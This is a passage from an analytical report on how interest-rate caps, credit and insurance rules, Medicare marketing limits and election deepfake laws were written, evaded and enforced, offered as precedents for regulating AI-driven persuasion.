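In 2018, Ohio closed most of the route payday lenders had used to avoid its Short-Term Loan Act. Credit services organisations can no longer arrange loans that are under $5,000, shorter than a year or above 28% APR. The legislature also barred lenders from using the small-loan and mortgage statutes to make loans of $1,000 or less, or loans lasting a year or less. These changes should push payday lenders to lend under the Act.

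But Ohio got lenders to accept its payday law partly by raising what they could charge under it. The law still limits interest to 28%, and now also allows a monthly fee of 10% of the loan, up to $30. Standaert calculates that a $300 loan over five months can cost $171, an APR of 206%. Another statute still allows a line of credit with $175 in upfront fees.

People disagree about whether that was a good bargain. Pew Charitable Trusts had recommended Colorado's 2010 reform as a model, saying that it saved borrowers more than $40 million a year and left credit widely available. Standaert, who works for the Center for Responsible Lending, which campaigns for caps of 36% or less, points out that one in four Colorado payday loans defaults. These claims are compatible, since a loan can be much cheaper than before and still cost more than many borrowers can afford.

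### Illinois and access to credit

Illinois first defined payday loans by length. Its 2005 law covered loans of up to 120 days, and by 2007 many lenders were writing instalment loans for slightly longer, according to the Consumer Federation of America. A 2010 amendment covered some of these longer loans but still allowed very high rates. In March 2021 the state stopped sorting loans by length and capped the annual rate on nearly all consumer loans from non-bank lenders at 36%, counting fees as the federal Military Lending Act does.

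In the best-known study of the cap's effects, from 2023, the economists Brandon Bolen, Gregory Elliehausen and Thomas Miller used credit-bureau data to estimate that the cap had cut the number of loans to subprime borrowers (people with poor credit records) by roughly 40%. The average loan to such borrowers grew by more than a third. Most of the borrowers they surveyed said they had since been unable to borrow when they needed to.

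That pattern makes sense because a two-week loan of $300 at a 36% annual rate earns the lender about $4, which won't pay for the staff time, let alone defaults. Lenders can cover their costs only on larger loans, so people who want a small sum may have to borrow more than they need or go without.

Supporters of the cap reply that the law is meant to reduce expensive lending, and that the number of loans doesn't show whether people are worse off without them. They have some support from research cited by the Department of Defense, in which the economists Scott Carrell and Jonathan Zinman found that access to payday loans made Air Force personnel perform worse and leave sooner. But service members can turn to military charities, which gave out $142 million in grants and interest-free loans in 2012. Civilians in Illinois have no charity support on that scale, so losing access to loans may well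 hurt them more.

A general cap therefore blocks some loans that would have helped the borrower. This is a real drawback of broad rules, and the Defense Department's fears in 2007 had some basis.

### Delegated definitions, all-in caps and anti-evasion clauses

Congress let the Defense Department define the loans that the federal cap would cover, so the Department could fix the definition without a new statute, while Ohio's legislature had to pass another law. Yet the federal fix took nine years, compared with ten in Ohio. The power to revise a definition evidently isn't enough if nobody has to use it. The Department acted after Congress, in 2013, required it to consult other agencies at least every two years and asked for a study of whether the rules needed to change.

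Delegation also created the original problem, because the Department narrowed a broad statute after banks had lobbied for an exemption. A legislature that delegates a definition can reduce this risk by setting a minimum scope that the agency may expand but not narrow.

An all-in price cap stops lenders from evading it by calling interest something else. The payday lender Advance America offered Pennsylvanians a $500 line of credit at 5.98% interest, plus a "participation fee" of $149 a month. The ordinary APR can leave out participation fees, application fees and some insurance, while the military APR counts them. As MoneyLion showed, the dispute then becomes whether the customer paid a fee for the loan or for something else.

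The anti-evasion clause in Illinois's 2021 law forbids any "device, subterfuge, or pretense" to escape the rate cap, and gives examples such as buying a borrower's property and leasing it back. It also covers lenders that use a bank as a front because federal law lets banks charge rates that a state forbids other lenders to charge. Under one of its tests, the true lender is whoever holds the main economic interest in the loan, even if the contract names someone else.

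Such clauses need someone to enforce them. Standaert argues that Ohio's attorney general could have challenged the broker scheme under existing law, as officials elsewhere did, but never tried. The Military Lending Act relies less on officials. Since 2013 borrowers have been able to sue for damages. A loan that breaks the act is also void from the start, so the borrower owes nothing on it, and a lender who tries to avoid the act with a clever contract risks losing the whole loan as well as being fined.

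### Credit decisions by algorithm

Software that decides who gets a loan is a closer comparison to automated persuasion than interest caps are, because it also sorts people by predicting their behaviour. US law regulates it mainly through duties that predate modern AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and other protected characteristics. The act and its regulation also require lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, or tell them how to get those reasons.

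The CFPB said lenders' existing duty to explain their decisions also covers decisions made with AI. In a 2022 circular, it said a lender can't excuse itself by saying its model is too complex to understand. If the lender can't identify the real reasons for a refusal, it can't lawfully use the model for that decision. In a second circular, in 2023, the CFPB said ticking the nearest reason on a standard form isn't enough. For example, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop has to say more than "purchasing history".

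This is a conduct-based duty that indirectly limits lenders' choice of technology. The same wording applies to a loan officer, a points system and a neural network, so nobody has to decide which of them is AI. But the duty is harder to meet with an opaque model, which gives lenders a reason to use models they can explain.

Enforcement has been sparse. New York's financial regulator investigated claims that the Apple Card's algorithm gave women lower credit limits than men. It examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. In July 2025 Massachusetts, relying on existing law rather than an AI statute, reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for unfair effects and had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black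 and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. It also alleged that Earnest gave some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons.

The Massachusetts case relied partly on "disparate impact", the principle that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects even if nobody intended them. Federal policy was moving away from this principle. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In November the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, while keeping the ban on intentional discrimination.

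The proposal would matter most for algorithms, though it doesn't single them out. A prejudiced loan officer may leave emails or testimony that show intent, but a model has no intentions and can disadvantage a group through a variable its designers chose innocently. As with a ban on "exploiting" gamblers, a test based on effects covers automated decisions that a test based on state of mind would miss.

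The duty to give reasons also has a limit that matters for persuasion, because it protects only people whom a lender turns down. The act gives people no right to a similar list of reasons when a model picks them out for an expensive loan because it predicts that they will accept.

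## What happened under insurance law?

US insurance regulators use both conduct-based and technology-specific rules. State law has long forbidden insurers and agents to mislead people into buying a policy, and more than half the states have recently added rules or guidance on insurers' use of AI. Most of these additions concern what insurers charge and which claims they pay, not how they sell, so they are useful evidence on how to supervise a model but weak evidence on how to stop one from being used to sell someone a bad policy. A British ban on charging loyal customers extra and US rules on selling Medicare plans are closer to persuasion, and both apply whatever software a company uses.

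### Twisting and unsuitable annuities

Suppose an agent persuades a retired woman to swap her life insurance policy for a new one. The agent truthfully tells her that the new policy pays out more, but doesn't mention that leaving the old one will cost her $4,000. In insurance law, this is "twisting". Agents are tempted to do it because a new policy usually earns them a much larger commission than an old one.

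Most state laws against twisting follow the *Unfair Trade Practices Act* (2021), a model law for legislatures from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate. Achievable, which publishes study guides for insurance exams, describes twisting as giving inaccurate or incomplete information to induce someone to give up or exchange a policy. An agent's true but partial comparison counts as incomplete. The rule also covers information that only tends to induce a switch, so a regulator doesn't have to prove a loss. But an accurate and complete sales pitch is not twisting, even if the agent times it for the week after a customer's husband dies.

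Under the model act, a misleading statement is an unfair trade practice only if the insurer openly and knowingly ignores the law, or makes such statements so often that they look like its normal way of doing business. Knowing disregard is hard to show when software wrote the message, but frequency is much easier to show because a chatbot that makes the same misleading comparison in a thousand conversations leaves a transcript of each one.

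An agent can describe a product accurately and still give bad advice. A separate NAIC model regulation addresses this for annuities, which are contracts that turn savings into a regular income. Nearly every state has adopted a version. The model has long required agents to learn about the customer's finances and aims, and to have reasonable grounds for believing that the annuity suits the customer. A 2020 revision added a duty to act in the customer's best interest. Before recommending a replacement, the agent must consider surrender charges, lost benefits and whether the customer has already replaced an annuity in the past 60 months. If no agent is involved, the insurer takes on the agent's duties, so they still apply when it sells through a chatbot.

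A suitability rule requires advice to fit the customer, so nobody has to decide whether the persuasion was manipulative. This test works for annuities because a regulator can compare the product with the customer's age, savings and need for cash. The test would be harder to apply to gambling because it is unclear what would make a bet suitable.

National figures on state discipline generally don't separate twisting and unsuitable annuity sales from other misconduct, so enforcement data on them are thin. The best-known case involved Prudential, whose agents had persuaded customers to use the savings in their old policies to buy new ones. In 1996 a task force of regulators from about 30 states recommended fines of $35 million. As in military lending, customers' own claims were a bigger threat than the fine. A class action over sales going back to 1982 eventually cost the company more than $2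 billion.

A conduct-based rule can also bind too few people. The NAIC set up a working group on the improper marketing of health plans in 2021, according to its *Amendments to the Unfair Trade Practices Model Act (#880)* (2024). The resulting amendments extended the model act to lead generators, companies that find potential customers and sell their details to insurers and agents.

### Colorado's rules on outside data and algorithms

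Colorado passed the main US statute on insurers' algorithms, Senate Bill 21-169, in 2021. It covers "external consumer data and information sources", which means information that an insurer uses to supplement traditional methods. Examples include credit scores, social media habits, purchases, education and court records. The statute also covers algorithms and predictive models that use such data.

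An insurer may use these tools, but not in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. The statute's test has three parts:

1. The data or model correlates with a protected characteristic.
2. Its use produces a disproportionately negative outcome for that group.
3. The outcome is worse than the group's expected losses and costs can justify.

Although the statute refers to a particular technology, it prohibits a result, so an insurer can violate it unintentionally. It also contains a general ban on unfair discrimination that doesn't mention data or software.

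The detailed duties are in a regulation that in 2023 applied only to life insurers. Since October 15, 2025, it has also covered private car insurance and health benefit plans, as Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) explains. The newly covered insurers had to file a progress report by December 2025 and comply fully by July 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI-Related Governance and Risk Management Obligations* (2025).

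Insurers must document how they design, test and monitor their models. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025) adds that they must ensure the outside data are credible and relevant, and that health insurers must keep a human involved in coverage decisions.

The testing rules are less advanced. In 2023 Colorado published a draft rule that would require life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums by race. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals, or 5% in premiums, would trigger further tests to find the variable responsible. The rule was still a draft in September 2025. Colorado therefore began regulating how insurers manage their models well before it settled how to measure the harm.

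The statute applies to marketing as well as pricing and claims, but it would do little about manipulative persuasion. An insurer could target recently bereaved people of every race equally without discriminating. The rules on algorithms also don't cover models that use only the insurer's own records. DraftKings' "elasticity" score, for example, relied on customers' recent activity with the company, and an insurer could use a similar score to time offers without falling under the rules. An insurer whose own records predict nearly as well as the data it buys could avoid the rules by dropping the outside data, with little loss of accuracy.

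### The NAIC's bulletin on AI

The NAIC took a more modest approach. In its model bulletin of December 2023, it defined AI and related terms and reminded insurers that decisions made with AI must comply with existing law, including on unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination (PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC Model Bulletin* (2024)). Twisting is therefore illegal whether it is done by a chatbot or a human agent.

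The bulletin mainly adds record-keeping. It tells insurers to have a written programme for managing AI, and regulators may ask to see documents about a system's development and use. Quarles' *States Adopt NAIC Model Bulletin on Insurers’ Use of AI* advises insurers to write audit rights into their contracts with AI suppliers, since regulators may also ask how they vetted those suppliers. Twisting was already an offence under the old law, and these records would make it easier for a regulator who suspected it to get evidence. A broad definition of AI is also less harmful here than in a ban, since a company covered by mistake has to keep more records but can still use its software.

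By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, and California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own rules or guidance (NAIC 2026). Only Hawaii had adopted it since March 2025.

Enforcement has been slower than adoption. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) saw no significant enforcement by May 2025 in states with the bulletin or similar rules. Since then, 11 or 12 states have begun testing a common tool for examining insurers' AI systems, according to Mitchell Williams' *National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) Spring 2026 Meeting Summary* (2026).

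Rules that name AI also attract political opposition that older rules do not. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order seeking to replace separate state AI rules with a single national framework. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* quotes a state regulator, Ommen, insisting that the states' work was consistent with federal law. If Congress displaced state laws on AI, Colorado's rules on algorithms would be an obvious target, while its ban on twisting would probably survive.

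### Britain's ban on penalising loyalty

British home and motor insurers used to raise prices each year for customers who renewed, a practice called "price walking". The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates them, found that most firms used complex and opaque techniques to identify the customers least likely to switch. Some also made leaving difficult, for example by requiring customers to phone to stop automatic renewal. Like a well-timed betting offer, these practices exploited a predictable weakness without any false statement.

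Since January 1, 2022, insurers have not been allowed to quote these customers a higher renewal price than they would offer them as new customers. The rule applies whether a spreadsheet or a neural network sets the price, and an inspector can check compliance by comparing the two prices. An error that raises someone's renewal price above the new-customer price is a breach even if nobody intended it.

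The FCA's economists assessed the results using millions of policies. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, report these average prices, which don't adjust for inflation:

| Customer | 2019–2021 | 2022 to early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Home, existing | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Motor, new | £458.24 | £569.38 |
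| Motor, existing | £437.48 | £460.19 |

In home insurance, the penalty for staying fell from about £95 to £49. The FCA thinks most of the remaining gap is legitimate. For example, people who care less about price tend to choose more expensive policies and also to stay longer. In motor insurance, existing customers paid considerably less than new ones after the ban, as they should, because they are much safer drivers on average.

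These averages can't show whether the ban made insurance cheaper overall, because inflation was high. Chan and colleagues therefore compared groups of policies that had been more and less exposed to price walking. They estimated that the ban cut motor insurance prices by £6.63 per policy, or just over 1%, with a range of £0.68 to £12.59. That would save drivers about £1.6 billion over ten years, compared with the £2.5 billion the FCA had predicted. They found no significant effect on home insurance prices.

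The ban had a clearer effect on how costs were split among customers than on the total they paid. New customers lost many of the cheap introductory deals, and the data couldn't show whether the customers who gained were vulnerable or wealthy enough not to bother shopping around.

Insurers also had two possible ways round the ban. In "brand cycling", a company attracts customers with one cheap brand, raises that brand's prices for everyone, then starts again with another. In "tiered pricing", it renames its existing policy "Gold" and offers new customers a cheaper "Bronze" version. Both can satisfy the rule, since each brand or tier charges new and renewing customers the same. The price comparison site Go.Compare found that the number of basic "essentials" car policies almost tripled after the ban.

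That increase might be evasion, or it might reflect demand for cheap cover while household costs were rising. The FCA's sample showed no general decline in what policies covered, although drivers had to pay more towards a claim. Fairer Finance, a consumer group, called it "strange" that the FCA distanced itself from the idea that its ban had accelerated the "hollowing out" of cover. The FCA was judging its own rule, and it conceded that its sample might have missed much of the growth in basic policies.

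Enforcement relies on routine reporting instead of complaints. A senior manager at each firm must confirm compliance every year, and firms submit data on prices by how long customers have been with them. The FCA found that most breaches were technical errors that showed no evidence of deliberate avoidance. Intelligent Insurer's *UK insurers talk the talk on fair pricing* describes an FCA review in which many firms had set out their approach clearly but often omitted key evidence of compliance.

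Small firms reported average one-off compliance costs of £5.0 million, more than twice the FCA's estimate, though only 11 firms, across all sizes, supplied figures.

The comparison with an otherwise identical customer could work for some kinds of persuasion. For example, a regulator could forbid a sportsbook from giving a customer who has just lost heavily a bigger bonus than the same customer would get after an ordinary evening. The regulator could check this from the company's records, without proving manipulation or asking whether AI chose the bonus. But the method requires something measurable, such as a price or a bonus, so it would not work well for a chatbot's conversation, which has no standard version to compare it with.

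### Selling Medicare plans

Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Many enrollees choose to get their benefits through private plans called Medicare Advantage, which insurers and brokers sell through television advertising and call centres. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, regulates that marketing.

Complaints about it rose sharply before CMS tightened the rules in 2022 and 2023:

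| Year | Marketing complaints |
|---|---|
| 2017 | About 5,700 |
| 2020 | 15,497 |
| 2021, excluding December | 39,617 |
| 2022 | About 36,000 |
| 2023 | About 32,000 |
| 2024 | About 35,000 |

The 2017 figure is from Axios' *Medicare Advantage has a marketing problem* (2022), and Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) quotes CMS's counts for 2020 and 2021. The later figures are estimates based on a report to Congress, in which CMS put marketing at 35–36% of all complaints about private Medicare plans. The categories may not match exactly.

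If the figures are comparable, complaints stopped climbing but remained at about six times their 2017 level. Enrolment was growing, so complaints per member probably fell somewhat more than total complaints. But nothing shows what would have happened without the new rules. Complaints are also a poor measure of deception because, as one person told KFF Health News (2023), people who don't realise an advertisement is fraudulent won't know to report it.

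The first new rule relied on disclosure. From 2022, companies selling plans from several insurers had to tell callers that they didn't offer every plan and where to learn about the others. CMS then reviewed hundreds of recorded calls and found that in over 80% of them, the seller discussed only one plan (Federal Register (2025)). A seller could read the disclaimer and then steer the caller as before. The labels on the chatbot's sponsored books also did little to prevent steering.

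CMS responded in 2023 with more precise rules, none of which depended on the seller's technology:

- Sellers had to give the disclaimer within the first minute of a call and say how many insurers and plans they represented.
- After a customer agreed to discuss plans, an agent generally had to wait 48 hours before a personal sales appointment.
- Sales events could not take place within 12 hours of an educational event in the same location.
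- Advertisements could not use words such as "best" without supporting evidence.

The disclaimer rule also covers email and online chat, so a company couldn't avoid it by replacing a call centre with a chatbot. The 48-hour wait gives customers time to ask a relative or change their minds. That time would also limit a chatbot's influence, especially since much of AI's effect on opinions fades.

CMS also required companies to submit more of their advertisements for approval before use. Georgetown CHIR's *How CMS Policies to Reverse Protections for Medicare Beneficiaries* cites a 2024 CMS statement that the agency had refused over 1,500 television submissions since 2023. A 2022 Senate report found that CMS had taken only one enforcement action over marketing since 2017, according to IntuitionLabs' *CMS Definition of Third-Party Marketing Organizations (TPMOs)*. Advance approval stopped far more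 advertising than later enforcement did, but it suits a fixed television script much better than a chatbot that writes something new for every customer. For chatbots, the closer precedent is CMS's requirement that sellers record their marketing calls and keep the recordings for years.

CMS had less success with brokers' pay. It capped commissions so that brokers would have less reason to steer people towards particular plans, but Medicare Rights Center describes how "administrative" payments let companies pay more. Renaming commissions in this way worked much as renaming interest did for lenders. CMS tried to close the gap with a rule in April 2024, and firms that support brokers challenged it in court (Bers, Kertesz and Lipschutz, *Marketing Medicare Advantage and Part D Plans*, 2025). The agency lost, according to Mintz's *CMS Releases the Proposed 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rules*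 (2025).

In April 2026 CMS abolished the rule on superlatives, the 48-hour wait and the 12-hour gap between events. Sellers can now give the disclaimer later in the call, as long as they give it before discussing a plan's benefits. CMS argued that its general ban on misleading claims already covered unsupported superlatives, according to KFF's *Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program Enhance Some Consumer Protections* (2026). It also argued that the waiting periods had no measurable benefit and burdened people who had to travel twice.

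A waiting period is a real burden for someone without a car. But the general ban is a poor substitute, because it doesn't stop an agent from rushing a customer with accurate information. The 48-hour standard has also been unstable. CMS introduced it in 2011 for cases where it was "practicable", dropped it in 2021 and restored it without that qualification in 2023. Because CMS can change the rule without new legislation, it can remove the rule as easily as repair it.

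According to Crowell's *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rule*, most of the 2026 changes took effect on October 1. The annual enrolment period began two weeks later, and complaints from that period will give the first indication of how well the general ban works without the waiting periods.

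## What happened under election-advertising law?

When lenders escaped a narrow definition, the Defense Department wrote a broader one. US lawmakers often can't do that with election advertising, because the First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind. Courts have confined election laws to narrow categories, and advertisers have made ads that fall outside them. The latest dispute is about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people.

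### "Magic words"

In 1974 Congress limited what people could spend independently "relative to a clearly identified candidate". The Supreme Court found that wording too vague in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), since almost any comment on a politician might count. It read the limit as covering only ads that expressly told people how to vote, with words such as "vote for", "elect" or "defeat", but still struck the limit down. The list became known as the "magic words" and survived in rules that made sponsors disclose their spending and stopped companies and unions from paying for such ads out of their general funds.

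One reason the Court gave for striking down the limit was that spenders could easily get around it by avoiding the words.

In 1996 a group called Citizens for Reform ran an ad in Montana about Bill Yellowtail, a candidate for Congress. It accused him of hitting his wife and failing to pay child support, and ended with "Call Bill Yellowtail. Tell him to support family values." The ad contained no magic words, so the law treated it as an issue ad rather than an election ad.

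The Supreme Court cited estimates of spending on such "issue ads" in *McConnell v. FEC* (2003):

| Election cycle | Different ads | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | About 100 | $135–150 million |
| 1997–98 | 423 | $250–340 million |
| 1999–2000 | 1,100 | More than $500 million |

Some of these ads really were about issues, so the totals overstate the evasion. But the Court also observed that advertisers would seldom use the magic words even if the law allowed them to. Advertisers therefore lost nothing by leaving the words out, which made this rule even easier to avoid than the 91-day limit on payday loans.

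### The 2002 definition

Congress responded in 2002 by regulating "electioneering communications". An ad qualifies if it names or shows a federal candidate and airs on broadcast, cable or satellite within 60 days of a general election or 30 days of a primary. Except in presidential races, it must also be able to reach at least 50,000 people in the candidate's state or district. Companies and unions could no longer pay for these ads from general funds, and other sponsors had to disclose their spending if it exceeded $10,000.

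An official could apply this test with a recording and a calendar, without judging what the ad was for. It would have covered the Yellowtail ad in the last 60 days of the campaign, but it also covered sincere lobbying. In 2004 the group Wisconsin Right to Life wanted to run ads asking people to contact their senators about stalled judicial nominations, and the test covered those ads because one of the senators, Russ Feingold, was up for re-election. The Supreme Court sided with the group in 2007 and limited the ban to ads that could only reasonably be read as an appeal to vote for or against someone. The ruling brought back the argument about an ad's meaning that the 2002 definition had been designed to avoid.

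Advertisers could also change the date or the medium. Swift Boat Veterans for Truth launched its first ad attacking John Kerry on August 5, 2004, about a month before the 60-day window opened. The group may have had other reasons for the timing, but the date kept that ad outside the definition.

The internet was a much larger gap, because the 2002 definition did not cover online ads. Borrell Associates, a research firm, estimated that online political advertising reached $1.4 billion in 2016, more than four times the 2012 figure. Facebook later found that Russian operators had spent about $100,000 on some 3,000 ads between 2015 and 2017. The Honest Ads Act would have extended the definition to paid online ads, but Congress did not pass it. Facebook said that the vast majority of the Russian ads did not mention the election or a candidate, so the bill would have missed most of them anyway.

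In 2010, *Citizens United v. FEC* struck down the ban on company and union spending and left only the disclosure requirements. Groups willing to disclose their spending could now openly say "vote for" a candidate. According to OpenSecrets, spending by groups other than candidates and parties rose from about $340 million in 2008 to more than $1 billion in 2012.

Congress took 26 years to close the gap that *Buckley* opened, and its fix limited spending for about eight years. The definition still doesn't cover the internet.

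### The Federal Election Commission's rule on impersonation

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign-finance law, chose to deal with AI through an old ban on fraud. In *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), the FEC called that ban "technology neutral". It covers fraudulent claims to be acting for a candidate or party, whether they are made with forged signatures, doctored photographs or AI-made audio.

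The ban has two parts. The first bars federal candidates and their agents from pretending to act for a rival candidate or party on a matter that damages the rival. The second applies to everyone, but only bars pretending to act for a candidate or party in order to raise money. The table applies both parts to invented cases.

| Case | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A Senate candidate's staff use a cloned voice to pose as the rival's campaign and insult voters | Yes |
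| An independent group makes the same calls | No, unless it asks for money or acts as a candidate's agent |
| A fraudster uses a candidate's cloned voice to collect donations | Yes |
| A candidate's ad, under the candidate's own name, includes a fake clip of the rival | Disputed |
| A citizen posts the fake clip and asks for nothing | No |

Something close to the disputed case happened in June 2023, when Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign posted a video that mixed real pictures of Donald Trump with apparently AI-made ones of him embracing Anthony Fauci. The campaign offered false evidence about Trump, which is a different kind of lie from pretending to be his campaign.

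Public Citizen, a consumer group, had petitioned the Commission in 2023 for a regulation that would treat deliberately deceptive deepfakes of a rival as fraudulent misrepresentation. It argued that a campaign that fabricates a rival's words is in effect speaking for the rival. The Commission declined. Its guidance makes clear that the law applies regardless of the technology used, but leaves open whether such a deepfake counts as fraudulent misrepresentation. Public Citizen objected to relying on existing law largely because of that uncertainty.

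The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, by contrast generally prefers existing law and voter education to new restrictions on AI in campaigns, which it thinks could burden legitimate speech. That is a reasonable argument for leaving the technology out of the rule, but a weaker one for covering the candidate's staff and not the independent group in the table, since both could do the same damage.

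The fundraising half has some record of enforcement. In 2010 a federal court in Texas found that telephone fundraisers had broken it by pretending to work for the Republican Party. The guidance on AI is harder to assess. By its own terms, it binds neither the Commission nor the public. The Commission also lost its quorum on May 1, 2025, seven months after issuing the guidance, and it can't open investigations or impose fines without four members. Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* still described campaigns as working without federal AI rules and under laws written for other problems.

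### Four state deepfake laws

More than two dozen states have passed laws on election deepfakes. Four from California, Minnesota and Montana have produced much of the litigation.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it covers | What it requires | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Anyone who distributes the content | Digitally made or altered media that looks authentic and is reasonably likely to harm a candidate or falsely undermine confidence in a result | No distribution, with labels for satire and for candidates' fakes of themselves | Permanently blocked for the plaintiffs |
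| California AB 2655 | Large online platforms | Similar content that users post | Removal within 72 hours of a report | Permanently blocked, with an appeal pending |
| Minnesota | Anyone who disseminates the content | Realistic fakes made public near an election, without consent and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | No dissemination | In force, with challenges continuing |
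| Montana SB 25 | Campaign advertisers | AI-made content that depicts a candidate or party with intent to injure a reputation or deceive a voter | A disclaimer in the last 60 days | Temporarily blocked for the plaintiffs |

Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", challenged both California laws and Minnesota's. On July 26, 2024, he posted a mock campaign ad, labelled as a parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom of California denounced the ad and signed both bills that September. Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

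### Strict scrutiny and AB 2839

Judge John Mendez blocked AB 2839 two weeks after Newsom signed it and made the order permanent in August 2025. His reasoning in *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) follows the usual steps in such cases.

California argued that AB 2839 targeted speech resembling fraud and defamation, which the First Amendment does not protect. Judge Mendez disagreed. Fraud requires that someone relied on a lie and was harmed by it, and defamation concerns damage to a reputation. AB 2839 required only that content be "reasonably likely" to cause harm, including harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects". Intent to deceive did not put the speech in an unprotected category either, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a case about a man who lied about winning a medal, that even deliberate lies can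 be constitutionally protected.

AB 2839 singled out speech by topic, viewpoint and speaker. It applied to content about candidates, officials and voting equipment. It punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not fakes that helped one, so a fabricated video of a candidate rescuing a child would have been legal. With a disclaimer, candidates and broadcasters could publish some content that others could not publish at all. A law that draws such distinctions faces strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test to pass.

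**3. Does the state have a compelling interest?** Mendez agreed with California that it does, because deepfakes can mislead voters and damage trust in elections. He cited the fake Biden robocalls before New Hampshire's 2024 primary.

**4. Is the law the least restrictive way to serve that interest?** California lost on this question. The state has to show that less restrictive methods would fail, not just that its own method is easier. Mendez thought the law could have covered only false statements about when, where and how to vote, or only lies that actually interfere with voting. It could also have let only harmed candidates sue. AB 2839 instead let any recipient sue, even over a repost, which invites people to use the law against their political opponents.

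Mendez also suggested fact-checking and education. California's expert had said that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to correct, while the plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, the system that lets users of X add corrections to posts. Mendez found only that California had not shown such corrections to be inadequate, and under strict scrutiny a lack of evidence counts against the state.

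The existing remedies he listed, such as defamation, are weak in elections because winning a case two years later does not change the election result. AB 2839 let people ask a court to stop the content, which is faster, but stopping speech before anyone has proved harm is the remedy courts are most reluctant to grant.

Mendez held that the law was unconstitutionally vague as well as too broad. A fake clip of a candidate calling for open borders could hurt or help that candidate, depending on who watches it. At the hearing, California's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video, which had started the dispute.

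Mendez also rejected the labelling requirement. Satirists could escape liability by stating that they had manipulated their content, but the required text was so large that it would often have filled the screen. Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He refused California's request for the more lenient test that courts apply to campaign-finance disclosures, such as the names of donors, because the state was dictating part of a creative work. Experiments suggest that labels do little to reduce persuasion, so a state would have trouble showing that a burdensome label is necessary.

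### Section 230 and AB 2655

AB 2655 was meant to control deepfakes by regulating the platforms that carry them, much as New York's sweepstakes law applies to payment companies. It failed for a reason unrelated to whether deepfakes are protected speech.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, says that an online service may not be treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides. It also overrides inconsistent state laws. Courts usually ask three things, and the answers for AB 2655 are fairly simple:

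1. Is the defendant an online service? X, YouTube and similar sites plainly are.
2. Does the law treat the service as a publisher? Deciding whether to keep or remove a post is what publishers do, and AB 2655 would have made that decision for the platform.
3. Did someone else provide the content? Users made and posted the videos.

The Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* quotes Mendez as saying that the platforms "don't have anything to do with these videos". He announced his decision in early August 2025. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *The Persuasion Lab* (2026), his written order of August 20 held that no part of the statute could be saved and did not rule on the First Amendment.

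This immunity does not depend on the technology or on whether the content is lawful. A state law that ordered platforms to take down hand-drawn libels would meet the same objection. The immunity does not protect the person who made the video, whom a state can still punish if the Constitution allows it. The answer to the third question could differ when a platform's own chatbot writes the content, because it is then much less clear that "someone else" provided it.

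California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. X's lawyers at Cahill (2026) count eleven outside briefs supporting X, including one from FIRE and TechFreedom (2026), two groups that campaign for free speech and lighter regulation of technology. X Corp. (2026) also relies on a second part of Section 230, which protects services that give people the technical means to restrict material. The court had not announced a decision by early December 2026, a month after the midterm elections. If it agrees with Mendez about Section 230, it won't need to decide whether AB 2655 violates the First Amendment.

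The Ninth Circuit's October 29, 2026, ruling in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* gives some idea of how the same court would approach that question. California had forbidden employers to punish workers who skipped meetings about the employer's political or religious opinions. The state argued that it was protecting a captive audience. That argument is sympathetic, since a worker who can't safely leave is easier to pressure. But the judges treated the law as a restriction on speech, even though on its face it restricted the act of punishing a worker, because the topic of the meeting decided when it applied. They therefore applied strict scrutiny and left the law blocked.

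### Minnesota

Minnesota's 2023 criminal law, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, covers anyone who disseminates a deepfake within 90 days before an election and "knows or reasonably should know" that it is one. The law applies only if the person shown did not consent and the sender intended to injure a candidate or influence the result. A 2024 amendment extended it to the absentee-voting period and the 90 days before a party's nominating convention. A state or local candidate who breaks the law now also forfeits the nomination or office.

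Kohls sued here too, with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit upheld a refusal to block the law while the case continues but did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

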